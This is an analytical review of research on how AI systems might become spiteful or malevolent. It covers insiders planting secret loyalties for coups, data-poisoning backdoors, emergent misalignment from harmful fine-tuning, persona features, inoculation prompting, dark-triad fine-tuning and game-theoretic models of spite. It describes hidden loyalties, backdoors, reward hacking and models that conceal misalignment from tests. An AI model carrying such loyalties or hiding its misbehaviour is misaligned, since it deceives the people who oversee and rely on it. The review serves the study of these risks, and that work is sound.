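Gaining power over a company doesn't by itself change what its AI values. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a leader might use such power. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems take over their work, someone who controls those systems needs far fewer human allies.

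The report emphasizes secret loyalties, in which a system appears to serve its official users but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. A senior figure at an AI company, or a skilled insider, might plant such a loyalty before governments and armies receive the system. If the system later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, so one act of tampering might affect many later systems.

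Davidson and his co-authors describe how an AI system could be made secretly loyal, but they are concerned with seizures of power rather than spite. Such a system might be willing to compromise if whoever it secretly serves was. But hidden loyalties could still spoil negotiations that would otherwise succeed, because a rival that suspects them can't tell whose interests the system represents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence on how much access a person would need to plant hidden behaviour in a model. It studies data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training text, and tests for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger phrase is present. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage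 of the training data, which becomes impractical for large models because they learn from so much text.

To test that assumption, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and varied the number of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

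The implanted behaviours were simple, however. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. In another, it made the model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning experiments it made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers did not try to implant a value, a loyalty or a dislike of anyone. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

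Spite would probably be harder to plant in this way. A spiteful system has to recognise chances to harm a rival across very different situations, whereas a model that produces gibberish only has to detect a phrase. General spite would also show up in ordinary testing because it doesn't depend on a trigger. A secret loyalty is an intermediate case, since it could stay dormant like a backdoor until one person's interests were at stake, but acting on it would take judgement. Souly and colleagues therefore show that hidden influence can take little effort to plant, but not that an outsider could give a model a malevolent character with similarly little effort. An insider who can change the training itself has less need for such methods.

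Changing a system's instructions takes even less effort. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the chatbot's instructions, not the underlying language model. The update was live for about 16 hours. The lines xAI singled out included instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to the company, these led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

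xAI described this as a mistake, and it is useful here for what it suggests about the mechanism, whatever anyone's intentions were. A few sentences, none of which asked for hatred, were apparently enough to change how a widely used system presented itself. The account is the company's own, and it concerns offensive posts, not a refusal to settle a dispute. The change was also conspicuous, and removing the instructions was the remedy.

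### A loyal AI or a spiteful one?

Even a malevolent person with full control over an AI may not want to make it malevolent. Dictators mostly want obedience. A Machiavellian ruler makes peace when it benefits him, and an AI that valued his enemies' suffering for its own sake might sabotage a truce he wanted. An AI that starts and stops fighting on his orders would serve him better. Conflict would then result from the ruler's malevolence, carried out through his orders, rather than from malevolence in the AI.

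This is a good objection, and it bears on Buhler's question about whether malevolent influence causes conflict-seeking preferences. Malevolent people could cause many AI conflicts without any AI having such preferences. For example, the obedient system in the data centre wrecked the scheduling software without having them.

But the difference between a spiteful AI and one that serves a spiteful person shrinks when the AI acts without constant supervision. No ruler can write an order for each of 10,000 negotiations, so the AI has to work out what he would want. If he would willingly accept losses to see a rival lose, an AI that serves him faithfully will bargain the same way, and the range of acceptable deals will narrow as much as if the AI were spiteful itself.

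A principal might also want hostility that he can't switch off, because it makes his threats easier to believe. In 1969 Nixon sent bombers with nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union to suggest that he was willing to escalate over Vietnam, but according to Harden, this gained him no leverage. Nixon could only appear willing to escalate, whereas a leader with an advanced AI could have it carry out the threat even if he later changed his mind. The result would look a lot like unforgivingness, and he might choose it for strategic reasons alone.

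It also matters which dark trait the person has. A Machiavellian has the least reason to want a spiteful AI. A sadist might enjoy one, and a vengeful person might want one to make his enemies suffer after his death, when he can no longer give orders. An AI might also inherit a malevolent person's habits, whatever that person wants. Althaus and Baumann cite research in which Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy all correlated with the use of "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. An AI that learns to negotiate from such a person's record could pick up those tactics even if he asked only for loyalty.

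The objection therefore seems right about the most direct route, since a malevolent person will often have better options than building an AI in his own image. It gives much less reason to doubt the risk of conflict, but it does change what would help. Training an AI to place no value on harm won't stop it from following a cruel order. Preventing that would require an AI that refuses some orders or answers to more than one person.

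### Buhler's other doubts

Buhler lists several further reasons not to focus on malevolent people, including that ordinary security work might stop many of them anyway. He thinks a malevolent person is more likely to buy an AI company's stolen secrets from another criminal than to steal them directly. The company can prevent that theft without knowing anything about the buyer's personality. This argument is convincing for theft, but security work doesn't help when the malevolent person decides who has access.

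He also notes that AI systems could become conflict-seeking by accident, with results as bad or worse. Catastrophes that malevolent people cause may also be unlikely, with most of the expected harm in a few extreme scenarios. Someone wary of betting on small probabilities will give these catastrophes less weight.

Drawing attention to these scenarios could also inspire someone to bring them about. Buhler thinks malevolent actors are much more likely to end humanity's future than to fill it with suffering, so stopping them matters less to anyone who doubts that this future would be good. He points out that the same doubt applies to most work on preventing extinction.

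Against all this, he argues that keeping malevolent people away from AI would be useful even if alignment failed, because it would make botched copies of cruel values less likely. He is quite uncertain, though, and thinks the objections may be as strong as the case for the work. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also says it isn't clear how large the problem is compared with others.

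Finally, Buhler questions the term "malevolence". He suspects that the traits to worry about may include some outside the dark tetrad, such as spite, unforgivingness or unbending pride. If the term expands to cover every trait that might cause conflict, arguments based on dictators and psychopaths no longer support claims about all of those traits.

Althaus replied that he and Baumann had never meant to exclude spite or unforgivingness. Because dark traits tend to occur together, he doubted that many people are very spiteful without any of the others, though he thought there were probably some. He also warned against treating all bad traits as the same.

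His reply answers the practical worry well, because an employer who screens for callousness and deceit will probably also turn away many spiteful people. It helps less with the question of cause, because we can't infer from a correlation between traits among people what a model learns from one person. A narcissist's emails might teach a model only to boast. Experimenters can test whether the model would also learn the other dark traits.

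## Does harmful training make a model malevolent?

The vindictive executive in the data-centre example wanted to train his company's negotiating system on his own emails. In the closest published experiments, which use cruder material, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples and another copy on harmless ones, then ask both about unrelated subjects. The first copy sometimes gives cruel or dangerous answers, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether ill will in training data can spread into a model's general character.

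### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested help with Python programming and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get cash and argued for wiping out humanity.

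*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on programming tasks doesn't by itself explain broad misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose didn't become broadly misaligned either.

The educational control matters most for the question of malevolence. If flawed code did the damage directly, for instance by making a model careless, it should have done so whatever the user's reason for wanting the code. But the reason changed what each answer implied about whoever gave it. Slipping a security hole into the work of someone who trusts you is sabotage, while writing the same hole for a teacher to show a class is ordinary help. The effect seems to have depended much more on this implied intent than on the content of the code.

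If that is right, the executive's emails could do more harm than a plain record of his deals. The record shows that he turned down an offer, but only the emails show that he did it to hurt someone. Betley and colleagues, however, were not malevolent, and they produced the effect with programming exercises. Training data can therefore imply ill will even if no malevolent person shaped it.

### Bad advice

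Later work found the same pattern in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than code. Turner and colleagues (2025) built controlled examples of it for other researchers to study. Domingues and colleagues cite this work and a related study as evidence that the pattern occurs across model families and sizes. It occurs even when training changes a model only through a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the network's existing parameters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. On that view, bad behavior learned in one area tends to spread to others unless something prevents it.

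*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports the most thorough controlled comparison. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. A second model judged whether the responses showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

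Training on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects led to broad misalignment, and training on correct answers didn't. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors led to slightly more measured misalignment than obvious ones. This may be because the judge set absurd answers aside as incoherent, and the copies trained on obvious errors gave more of those. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that the copies were responding to deceit, even though a subtle error looks more like a trick.

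Some evidence suggests that the training does more than wear away a model's safety habits. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and so had few such habits to lose. It still became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning instead of example answers. A grader gave o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, a high score whenever its advice was wrong. Broad misalignment appeared again, and it was stronger in a version without safety training. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training drew on something already present in the model. Some of the trained models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona or as "AntiGPT".

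The wrong answers in these experiments came from a language model, so the results may not extend directly to the executive's emails. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on flawed human-written material, they saw broad misalignment only if the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Real human text is also more mixed than a file in which every answer is wrong, and even a vindictive executive's emails would include many routine messages.

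### Harmless data with harmful effects

Training data that looks harmless can also have such effects. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts that were individually harmless but together implied a malevolent figure, and the model adopted that figure's persona. The same kind of generalisation also occurs without malice. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of American states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

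Someone screening the training data for hateful text would have approved all of those facts. The malice must have come mostly from what the model had already learned about such a person in pretraining. So a malevolent person influenced the result through the historical record, without access to any AI company.

Other cases fit the idea of implied malice less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model somewhat misaligned, whereas training on popular tastes did not. They propose that the model still picks up malign intent from the data, which is hard to believe when the tastes are so harmless. Training on any strange material may instead push a model away from its usual character, sometimes towards an unpleasant one.

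*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of this kind of research, repeated the experiment on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It counted 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned after training on odd tastes, and 4.52% after training on scatological but harmless answers. The paper treats these rates as a baseline. A study that finds 5% misalignment after training on cruel text may have measured only the effect of odd text. To show an effect of cruelty, it would need a control that is equally odd but kind.

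### How a persona could spread a trait

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer an explanation that covers most of these results. They call it the persona selection model, and it has four steps:

1. To continue a story in which David gives Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job, a network in pretraining has to represent David's motives. By the end it can simulate a great many characters, or personas.
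2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning refine one character, the Assistant, from material that the network already has.
3. Any further training example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is less likely to be a competent, honest helper and more likely to be malicious. Training strengthens the traits that would make the example unsurprising.
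4. Those traits occur together with others in human writing, so the change also shows in conversations about money, politics or medicine.

The account explains why the educational control worked, since someone who writes insecure code for a class has given no sign of malice. It also predicts that if the executive's emails read like the work of a man who enjoys ruining his suppliers, training on them should make the Assistant more like such a man in general, including in ways the emails never show. The effect should be weaker if the emails seem to come from a tired man with a bad temper.

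Marks and colleagues also report that when they gave Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it completed the sentence with making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training rewarded it. The model had apparently drawn on a familiar character. However, they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and they leave open whether a model could have aims of its own apart from the character it presents.

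The rival explanations are hard to rule out. Domingues and colleagues group them by whether they are based on a persona inside the model, the intent or context that the data imply, or the training process itself. These explanations make competing predictions, but nobody can yet test them against each other because each relies on experiments with different models, data and training settings. The persona and implied-intent explanations are also easy to combine, as Marks and colleagues do when they treat intent as a clue to character.

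### What happens when researchers change a feature

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a model's training data with its later behaviour. Researchers can also look for the persona inside the network and alter it directly. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network, breaks these down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Closely related work at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies persona vectors, patterns of activation that correspond to particular character traits. Researchers can use these vectors to strengthen or weaken a trait.

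Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for those that became more active after training on wrong answers, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then amplified the candidates one at a time in the original model and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that the ordinary text that activates this feature most is mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, including a German airman in 1941 laughing about firing on a crowd.

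The feature's greater activity in misaligned models does not by itself show that it caused their misalignment, since it could be a side effect. Amplifying the feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any harmful training. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned models. Suppressing it in those models reduced their misalignment, so their behaviour depended on it at least in part.

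The suppression was nearly complete for the model trained on insecure code, but less so for the one trained on bad legal advice, so something else must contribute to that model's misalignment. The method is also imprecise. OpenAI acknowledges that amplification strong enough to misalign the model sometimes made it ramble or stop abruptly, and Wang and colleagues capped the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

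*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a later OpenAI study, points to one of the missing contributors. It examined features that become less active after harmful training and found several that make a misaligned model behave well again when researchers turn them back up. Turning many of the same features down in the original model did little to misalign it. So harmful training weakens the model's usual helpful character as well as strengthening a nasty one. These two changes have quite different implications for conflict. A negotiating system that has only become less inclined to help might give careless advice, but it has no more motive than before to make its rival lose.

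The name "toxic persona" is also stronger than the experiments can support. Researchers chose it after reading the text that activated the feature. The feature might represent cruelty or a style of speech common among villains, and the misalignment questions don't distinguish between the two.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational control changed the user's request but kept the flawed code the same. Tan and colleagues turned this into a general technique. Before fine-tuning, they add a short instruction to each example that explicitly asks for the bad trait. After fine-tuning, they test the model without the instruction.

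They first tested a harmless case, training models to answer arithmetic problems in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained this way normally picks up both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, the model learned only the capitals as a general habit.

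For emergent misalignment, the added instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It was tested on GPT-4.1 with three sets of training data: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), and the unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the model trained with the instruction was much less misaligned than one trained on the same answers without it. It still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The result also held for GPT-4.1-mini and for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

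Tan and colleagues used a placebo to test whether any extra sentence would have this effect by making the training examples look different from the test. One effective instruction told the model that its code often contained a subtle error. The placebo had very similar wording but didn't mention an error, and it gave no protection. Wording also had smaller effects, with instructions that mentioned malice working better than ones that mentioned only evil.

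A further experiment tests whether an instruction works by making the training data less surprising. The researchers first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and then trained it on Spanish answers under the instruction "You are Bob". The instruction kept Spanish from becoming a general habit, and it could only have worked because of what the model had learned about Bob. A similar instruction about a second character, Alice, had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why.

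These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a model's broader character depends on what its training examples seem to imply about the model, because the answers stay fixed and only the explanation for them changes. They suggest that a developer who had to train on a cruel person's records could limit the damage by labelling the records as a cruel person's.

However, this protection is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally, and that a one-line instruction about the sort of code the model writes could bring back the broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 that found some remedies hide misalignment without removing it, so a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves in contexts that resemble its training. An inoculated negotiating system might treat most partners fairly but become vindictive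 when a conversation resembled the executive's emails. The experiments also covered only learning from written examples, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether the technique would work in reinforcement learning.

### Do dark traits cluster in models?

A model that recommends bank robbery is misaligned, but it may not be malevolent in the psychologists' sense. Althaus doubted that many people are very spiteful without having other dark traits. If the same were true of models, training one to be manipulative would tend to make it spiteful too, even if nobody wanted that.

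Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested something close to this. The dark triad is the dark tetrad without sadism. They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on standard personality questionnaires, answered to give the highest possible score for one trait. The training sets had as few as 36 questions. As a control, they trained other copies on the same questions with the opposite answers. All the models then took a different questionnaire, which shared no items with the training data and scored each trait from 1 to 5.

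| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Training a model on any one trait raised its scores on all three. Psychopathy rose the most in each case, even in the models trained only on narcissistic answers. The copies trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the untrained models on every trait. The training seems to have moved the models along one general dimension, much as the dark factor of personality would predict.

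Results changed on other tests too, which suggests the models learned more than how to fill in questionnaires as an unpleasant person would. In moral dilemmas where no common ethical theory would excuse the harm, untrained models endorsed it 22% of the time, compared with 54% for models trained on Machiavellian answers. In a game that rewarded lying, the average number of lies, out of a possible three, rose from 1.03 to 1.44 in models trained on all three traits together. The same training affected some models much more than others.

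The study's closest measure of spite is a scale for taking pleasure in other people's pain. A low score probably means more pleasure, because among the 318 people Lulla and colleagues also tested, those with darker personalities scored lower. The Machiavellian models' scores fell from 4.64 to 2.39. If low scores do mean more pleasure, training on manipulativeness also produced something like sadism, at least in the models' self-reports.

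Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found more mixed results by changing features directly. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answer 140 questionnaire items once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two. They chose three, labelled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. They amplified these features in the ordinary model and tested it on twelve invented situations, again scored from 1 to 5.

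The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15, still well below the middle of the scale. Berg and Lulla report this as an effect size of 10.62, which would be enormous in a study of people. The figure is so high because they compared five runs of the same model, which barely differed from each other.

Some behaviours changed much more than others. The model became readier to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work. Its willingness to retaliate after a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4. But two scores for deceit, including one for hiding a defect from a car buyer, stayed at the lowest possible level. The features also had different effects individually. Manipulation raised exploitation without affecting aggression, and no single feature raised retaliation above 2.4.

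Berg and Lulla conclude that antisocial tendencies in this model are separable. They think this may be because safety training has concentrated on honesty and left the model less protected against other vices. Some of their evidence about deception is weak. A game about lying gave the same results under every condition, even when they simply instructed the model to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game may not be able to detect a change. The two situations that called for deceit are better evidence because the model's scores on them can change. Under the same instruction, it averaged 4.83 across all twelve situations, which would be impossible unless its scores on those two had also risen.

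The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Training on a persona may shift several components at once because they occur together in human writing, while a researcher who intervenes directly on the network can shift one and leave the rest. Even in Berg and Lulla's experiment, all three self-reported traits rose when the researchers amplified the features together. That resembles the pattern in people and gives some support to the worry that a model trained on one vice will acquire others, but it doesn't support treating deceit, callousness and spite as a single trait that one test can detect.

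Berg and Lulla also give a reason to distrust questionnaires. They chose a second set of features by searching for labels such as "threats" and "narcissistic". Amplifying these features raised the model's self-reported dark traits but had no measurable effect on its responses to the twelve situations. A model can apparently describe itself as darker without acting darker, and much of Lulla and colleagues' evidence for clustering is self-description.

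### From a nasty persona to a refused settlement

The size of all these effects depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models in the same way on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matched copies on good answers to the same questions. They measured how much more often each model behaved badly after training, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as bad as possible. The matched copies hardly changed. Among the harmfully trained models, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

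Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may not have reached enough of the network to change the model's behavior. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure code that started this research produced no misalignment on eight of Betley's original questions, though it did increase discriminatory answers. The training was light, with a single pass through the data.

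Measurement adds more uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training text. In its experiments, whether models quickly returned to good behaviour after training on good examples depended largely on response length.

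The larger problem for conflict is that neither study tests whether the model would refuse a fair settlement. Wang and colleagues' 44 questions cover topics such as health, dangerous hobbies, opinions about people and what the model would do as ruler of the world. Domingues and colleagues measure eight behaviours, including abusive language, hostility to humans, flattery and made-up facts. Among the experiments described here, the closest to such a test is Berg and Lulla's single question about a public insult, which doesn't involve a bargain.

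So we are still inferring that a nasty persona would narrow the bargaining range. The inference is reasonable, because a character who recommends robbery and wants humanity gone probably doesn't care much about a rival's losses and may enjoy them. But a character who is willing to rob people may also be willing to accept a good deal. Domingues and colleagues show that models with the same overall score often differ in how they misbehave. In 68% of the pairs with identical scores on Betley's questions, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to any particular trait, and there is no reason to expect spite to be an exception.

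The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers include several of those behind inoculation prompting, has written most directly about this gap. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that the Center's earlier experiments dealt mainly with traits that could cause suffering through conflict. The Center is now also concerned about AI systems that want to cause suffering for other reasons, so it gives more weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It also wants to learn how such traits arise and how to steer them, whereas its earlier work focused on measuring them.

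The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that if AI systems end up misaligned, it would be better for them to be indifferent to people than actively malicious, because powerful people with malicious traits have already caused great suffering. *A Case for Model Persona Research* adds that preventing malicious personas would probably also reduce the risk of extinction. The documents making this case give reasons and plans, but they don't report measurements of spite, sadism or punitiveness in any model. The group's published experiments on inoculation measured misalignment in general.

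The agenda claims that an assistant's character is largely a recombination of existing personas, but cautions that this is more likely to hold for models that learn from examples of good answers than for models that learn by reinforcement on tasks with checkable results. A model trained by reinforcement could become hostile because hostility earned a high score, whether or not it resembled any character in human writing.

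## Can training produce hostility that nobody intended?

Training could make a system spiteful even if nobody wanted that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's report on spite, by Macé and colleagues, lists four ways this could happen:

- Spite can work as a commitment device. Rivals who know that an agent will accept losses to hurt them may give way, so the agent scores better.
- Spite can be a direct route to reward if training ranks agents against each other, because a rival's loss then improves an agent's standing.
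- A system can pick up spite from people, by imitating them or by working out what they seem to want.
- A lesson can spread further than it should. A system that learned to punish cheats in order to deter them might go on punishing when there is nobody left to deter.

The evidence for these possibilities is uneven. The case for spite as a commitment device or a route to reward rests mainly on mathematical models of evolution. Language models clearly absorb character from human text, but the experiments showing this used specially built data. Language models also apply lessons too broadly, including when trained on an AI company's own programming tasks, but the results were deceit and sabotage, which differ from spite.

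### When rivals give way to a spiteful agent

In economic models of how preferences evolve, an agent acts on what it wants, but selection depends only on what it earns. An agent that wants something besides earnings can still earn more than its rivals because of how they respond to it. Training is similar in that the algorithm adjusts a system according to its score, while the system may come to value something other than the score.

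*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, describes a simple model in which selection can produce spite. Two agents choose levels of activity, a and b. The agent that chose a earns a(κb + m − a), where m is a positive constant and κ is negative if each agent's activity hurts the other. Each agent maximises its own earnings plus α times the other's, so an agent with a negative α is spiteful. In 2000 the economist Alex Possajennikov showed that selection settles on α = κ/(2 − κ), which is negative whenever each agent's activity hurts the other.

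Setting κ to −1 and m to 12 turns this into a small market. Two AI systems, A and B, each decide how many units of the same product to sell, and the price of a unit is 12 minus the total number sold. The formula gives α = −1/3, so a spiteful system will give up a dollar if its rival loses more than three. The outcomes are:

| Situation | A sells | B sells | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
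| Neither is spiteful | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A is spiteful and B knows it | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| A is spiteful and B doesn't know it | 4.7 | 4 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Both are spiteful and both know it | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

A's spite leads it to flood the market. B foresees this and cuts back, which raises A's earnings above 16. When B becomes spiteful too, each earns 13.5, less than at the start. But if only one of them gave up its spite, its earnings would fall further, to 13. Selection can therefore get stuck at an outcome that is worse for everyone.

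All this happens only if B can observe or infer A's spite. If B can't, it keeps selling 4 units, and A's extra sales reduce A's own earnings. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* finds that only selfish preferences are stable when information is incomplete in this way.

In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) give an example in which distorted preferences survive even though rivals observe them only some of the time, with errors, or through costly signals. They also prove that in almost every game, some degree of almost any distortion benefits the agent if rivals can see it. A small distortion moves the agent only slightly away from its best choice, so it loses almost nothing directly, and it can gain much more from the change in its rivals' behaviour.

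This result applies to altruism as well as spite. Heifetz and colleagues point out that where a little altruism helps an agent, a little spite hurts it, and vice versa. Whether selection favours altruism or spite depends partly on the game. Spite tends to do well where more activity by one side makes extra activity less worthwhile for the other, as in the market above or in the game of Chicken.

The first of two further objections is that B might ignore A's preferences and commit to selling 4 units whatever happens. A then gains nothing from its spite, just as when B doesn't know about the spite. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once agents can make such commitments, spite is no longer the only stable strategy.

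The other objection involves a "secret handshake". Suppose a few agents act like the spiteful majority when they meet it but sell only 3 units when they meet each other. They earn 18 in those meetings, more than anyone else, so they spread. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proves that when agents can have any preferences and can observe each other's, a stable outcome must be efficient. That would rule out the outcome in which both systems earn 13.5.

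DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that these alternatives also have drawbacks. An agent that recognises its own kind needs a more complicated strategy. A fixed rule is simple in one game, but an agent that plays many games needs a separate rule for each. In their simulations, a large enough penalty on rules that apply to only one game led the population back to a general strategy with altruism or spite built in. A language model trained on thousands of different tasks is closer to the many-game case than to the single market. However, the simulations assume the size of the penalty, so they can't show whether it is large enough in a real model.

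Stubbornness can survive under weaker conditions than spite, because rivals don't have to see it directly. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, consider a population in which some players calculate their best move and others follow a fixed rule, such as insisting on a certain share. Calculating slightly lowers a player's payoff. Abreu and Sethi show that however small this reduction is, a stable population must contain some players who follow a fixed rule. If everyone calculated and always agreed on an even split, a player that insisted on half would get the same deal without the reduction, so its kind would spread.

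Stubborn players also change how the others behave. A player who holds out longer seems more likely never to give way, so others can gain by imitating stubborn players. *Bargaining and reputation*, a laboratory study by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, found that people did imitate the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced. The resulting harm varies. An earlier version of Abreu and Sethi's *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* reports that stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of everything there was to divide.

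A stubborn system need not wish anyone harm. One that always insists on half of the computing time will get along with most partners and fight only with a system that insists on more than half. It is closer to the unforgiving agents described earlier than to spiteful ones.

Training rewards either trait only if the other agents adjust to the one being trained. A negotiating system that practises against a fixed script gains nothing from a fearsome reputation. The pressure is more plausible if the same agents meet repeatedly, keep records of each other's behaviour, or can read each other's code. Those conditions would also help AI systems avoid fights caused by uncertainty. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest removing games like Chicken from training, which sacrifices less than making agents harder to read.

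### When a rival's loss improves your score

Spite can also be advantageous when rivals don't react to it. In 1970, the biologist W. D. Hamilton described one way this could happen in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*. According to *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a later letter to *Nature*, he predicted that animals might evolve to harm others, even when doing so also harmed themselves, if they harmed only individuals less closely related to them than average. The victims' losses would then leave more for the attacker's relatives. Examples in nature are extraordinarily rare, as *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes.

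AI systems in training have no relatives in this sense, so a result about small populations is more relevant to them. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that selection in a finite population favours agents that both raise their own payoffs and lower their competitors'. The effect gets stronger as the population shrinks.

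Suppose an act lowers an agent's score by 1 point and one rival's score by 3. If training selects for absolute score, it will select against this act. Now suppose training selects for an agent's own score minus the average score of the others. With N agents in total, the rival's loss lowers that average by 3/(N − 1), so the act helps the agent if 3/(N − 1) is greater than 1, which is true when there are fewer than four agents.

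| Number of agents | Change in own score | Change in others' average | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make one other agent lose 3. Selecting agents on relative score favours this act when there are two or three agents, is neutral with four, and works against it with five. If three agents all learn to do it, each harming the next, each loses 4 points and none gets ahead.

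A larger population gives less protection when an agent can do a lot of harm while losing little itself. An act that lowers the agent's score by 1 point and one rival's by 100 improves the agent's position relative to its rivals' average in a population of up to 100. If the act hurts every rival at once, the size of the population makes no difference. When each rival loses 3 points, their average falls by 3 however many there are. Corrupting the scheduling software in a data centre that dozens of systems share could be such an act.

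Biologists disagree about whether to call such behaviour spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that it is selfish, because the actor gains from harming its competitors. The distinction matters for AI because a system that harms rivals to raise its rank has a reason to stop when nobody is ranking it. Schaffer's result explains why training might reward the behaviour, but not whether the system would come to value the harm for its own sake.

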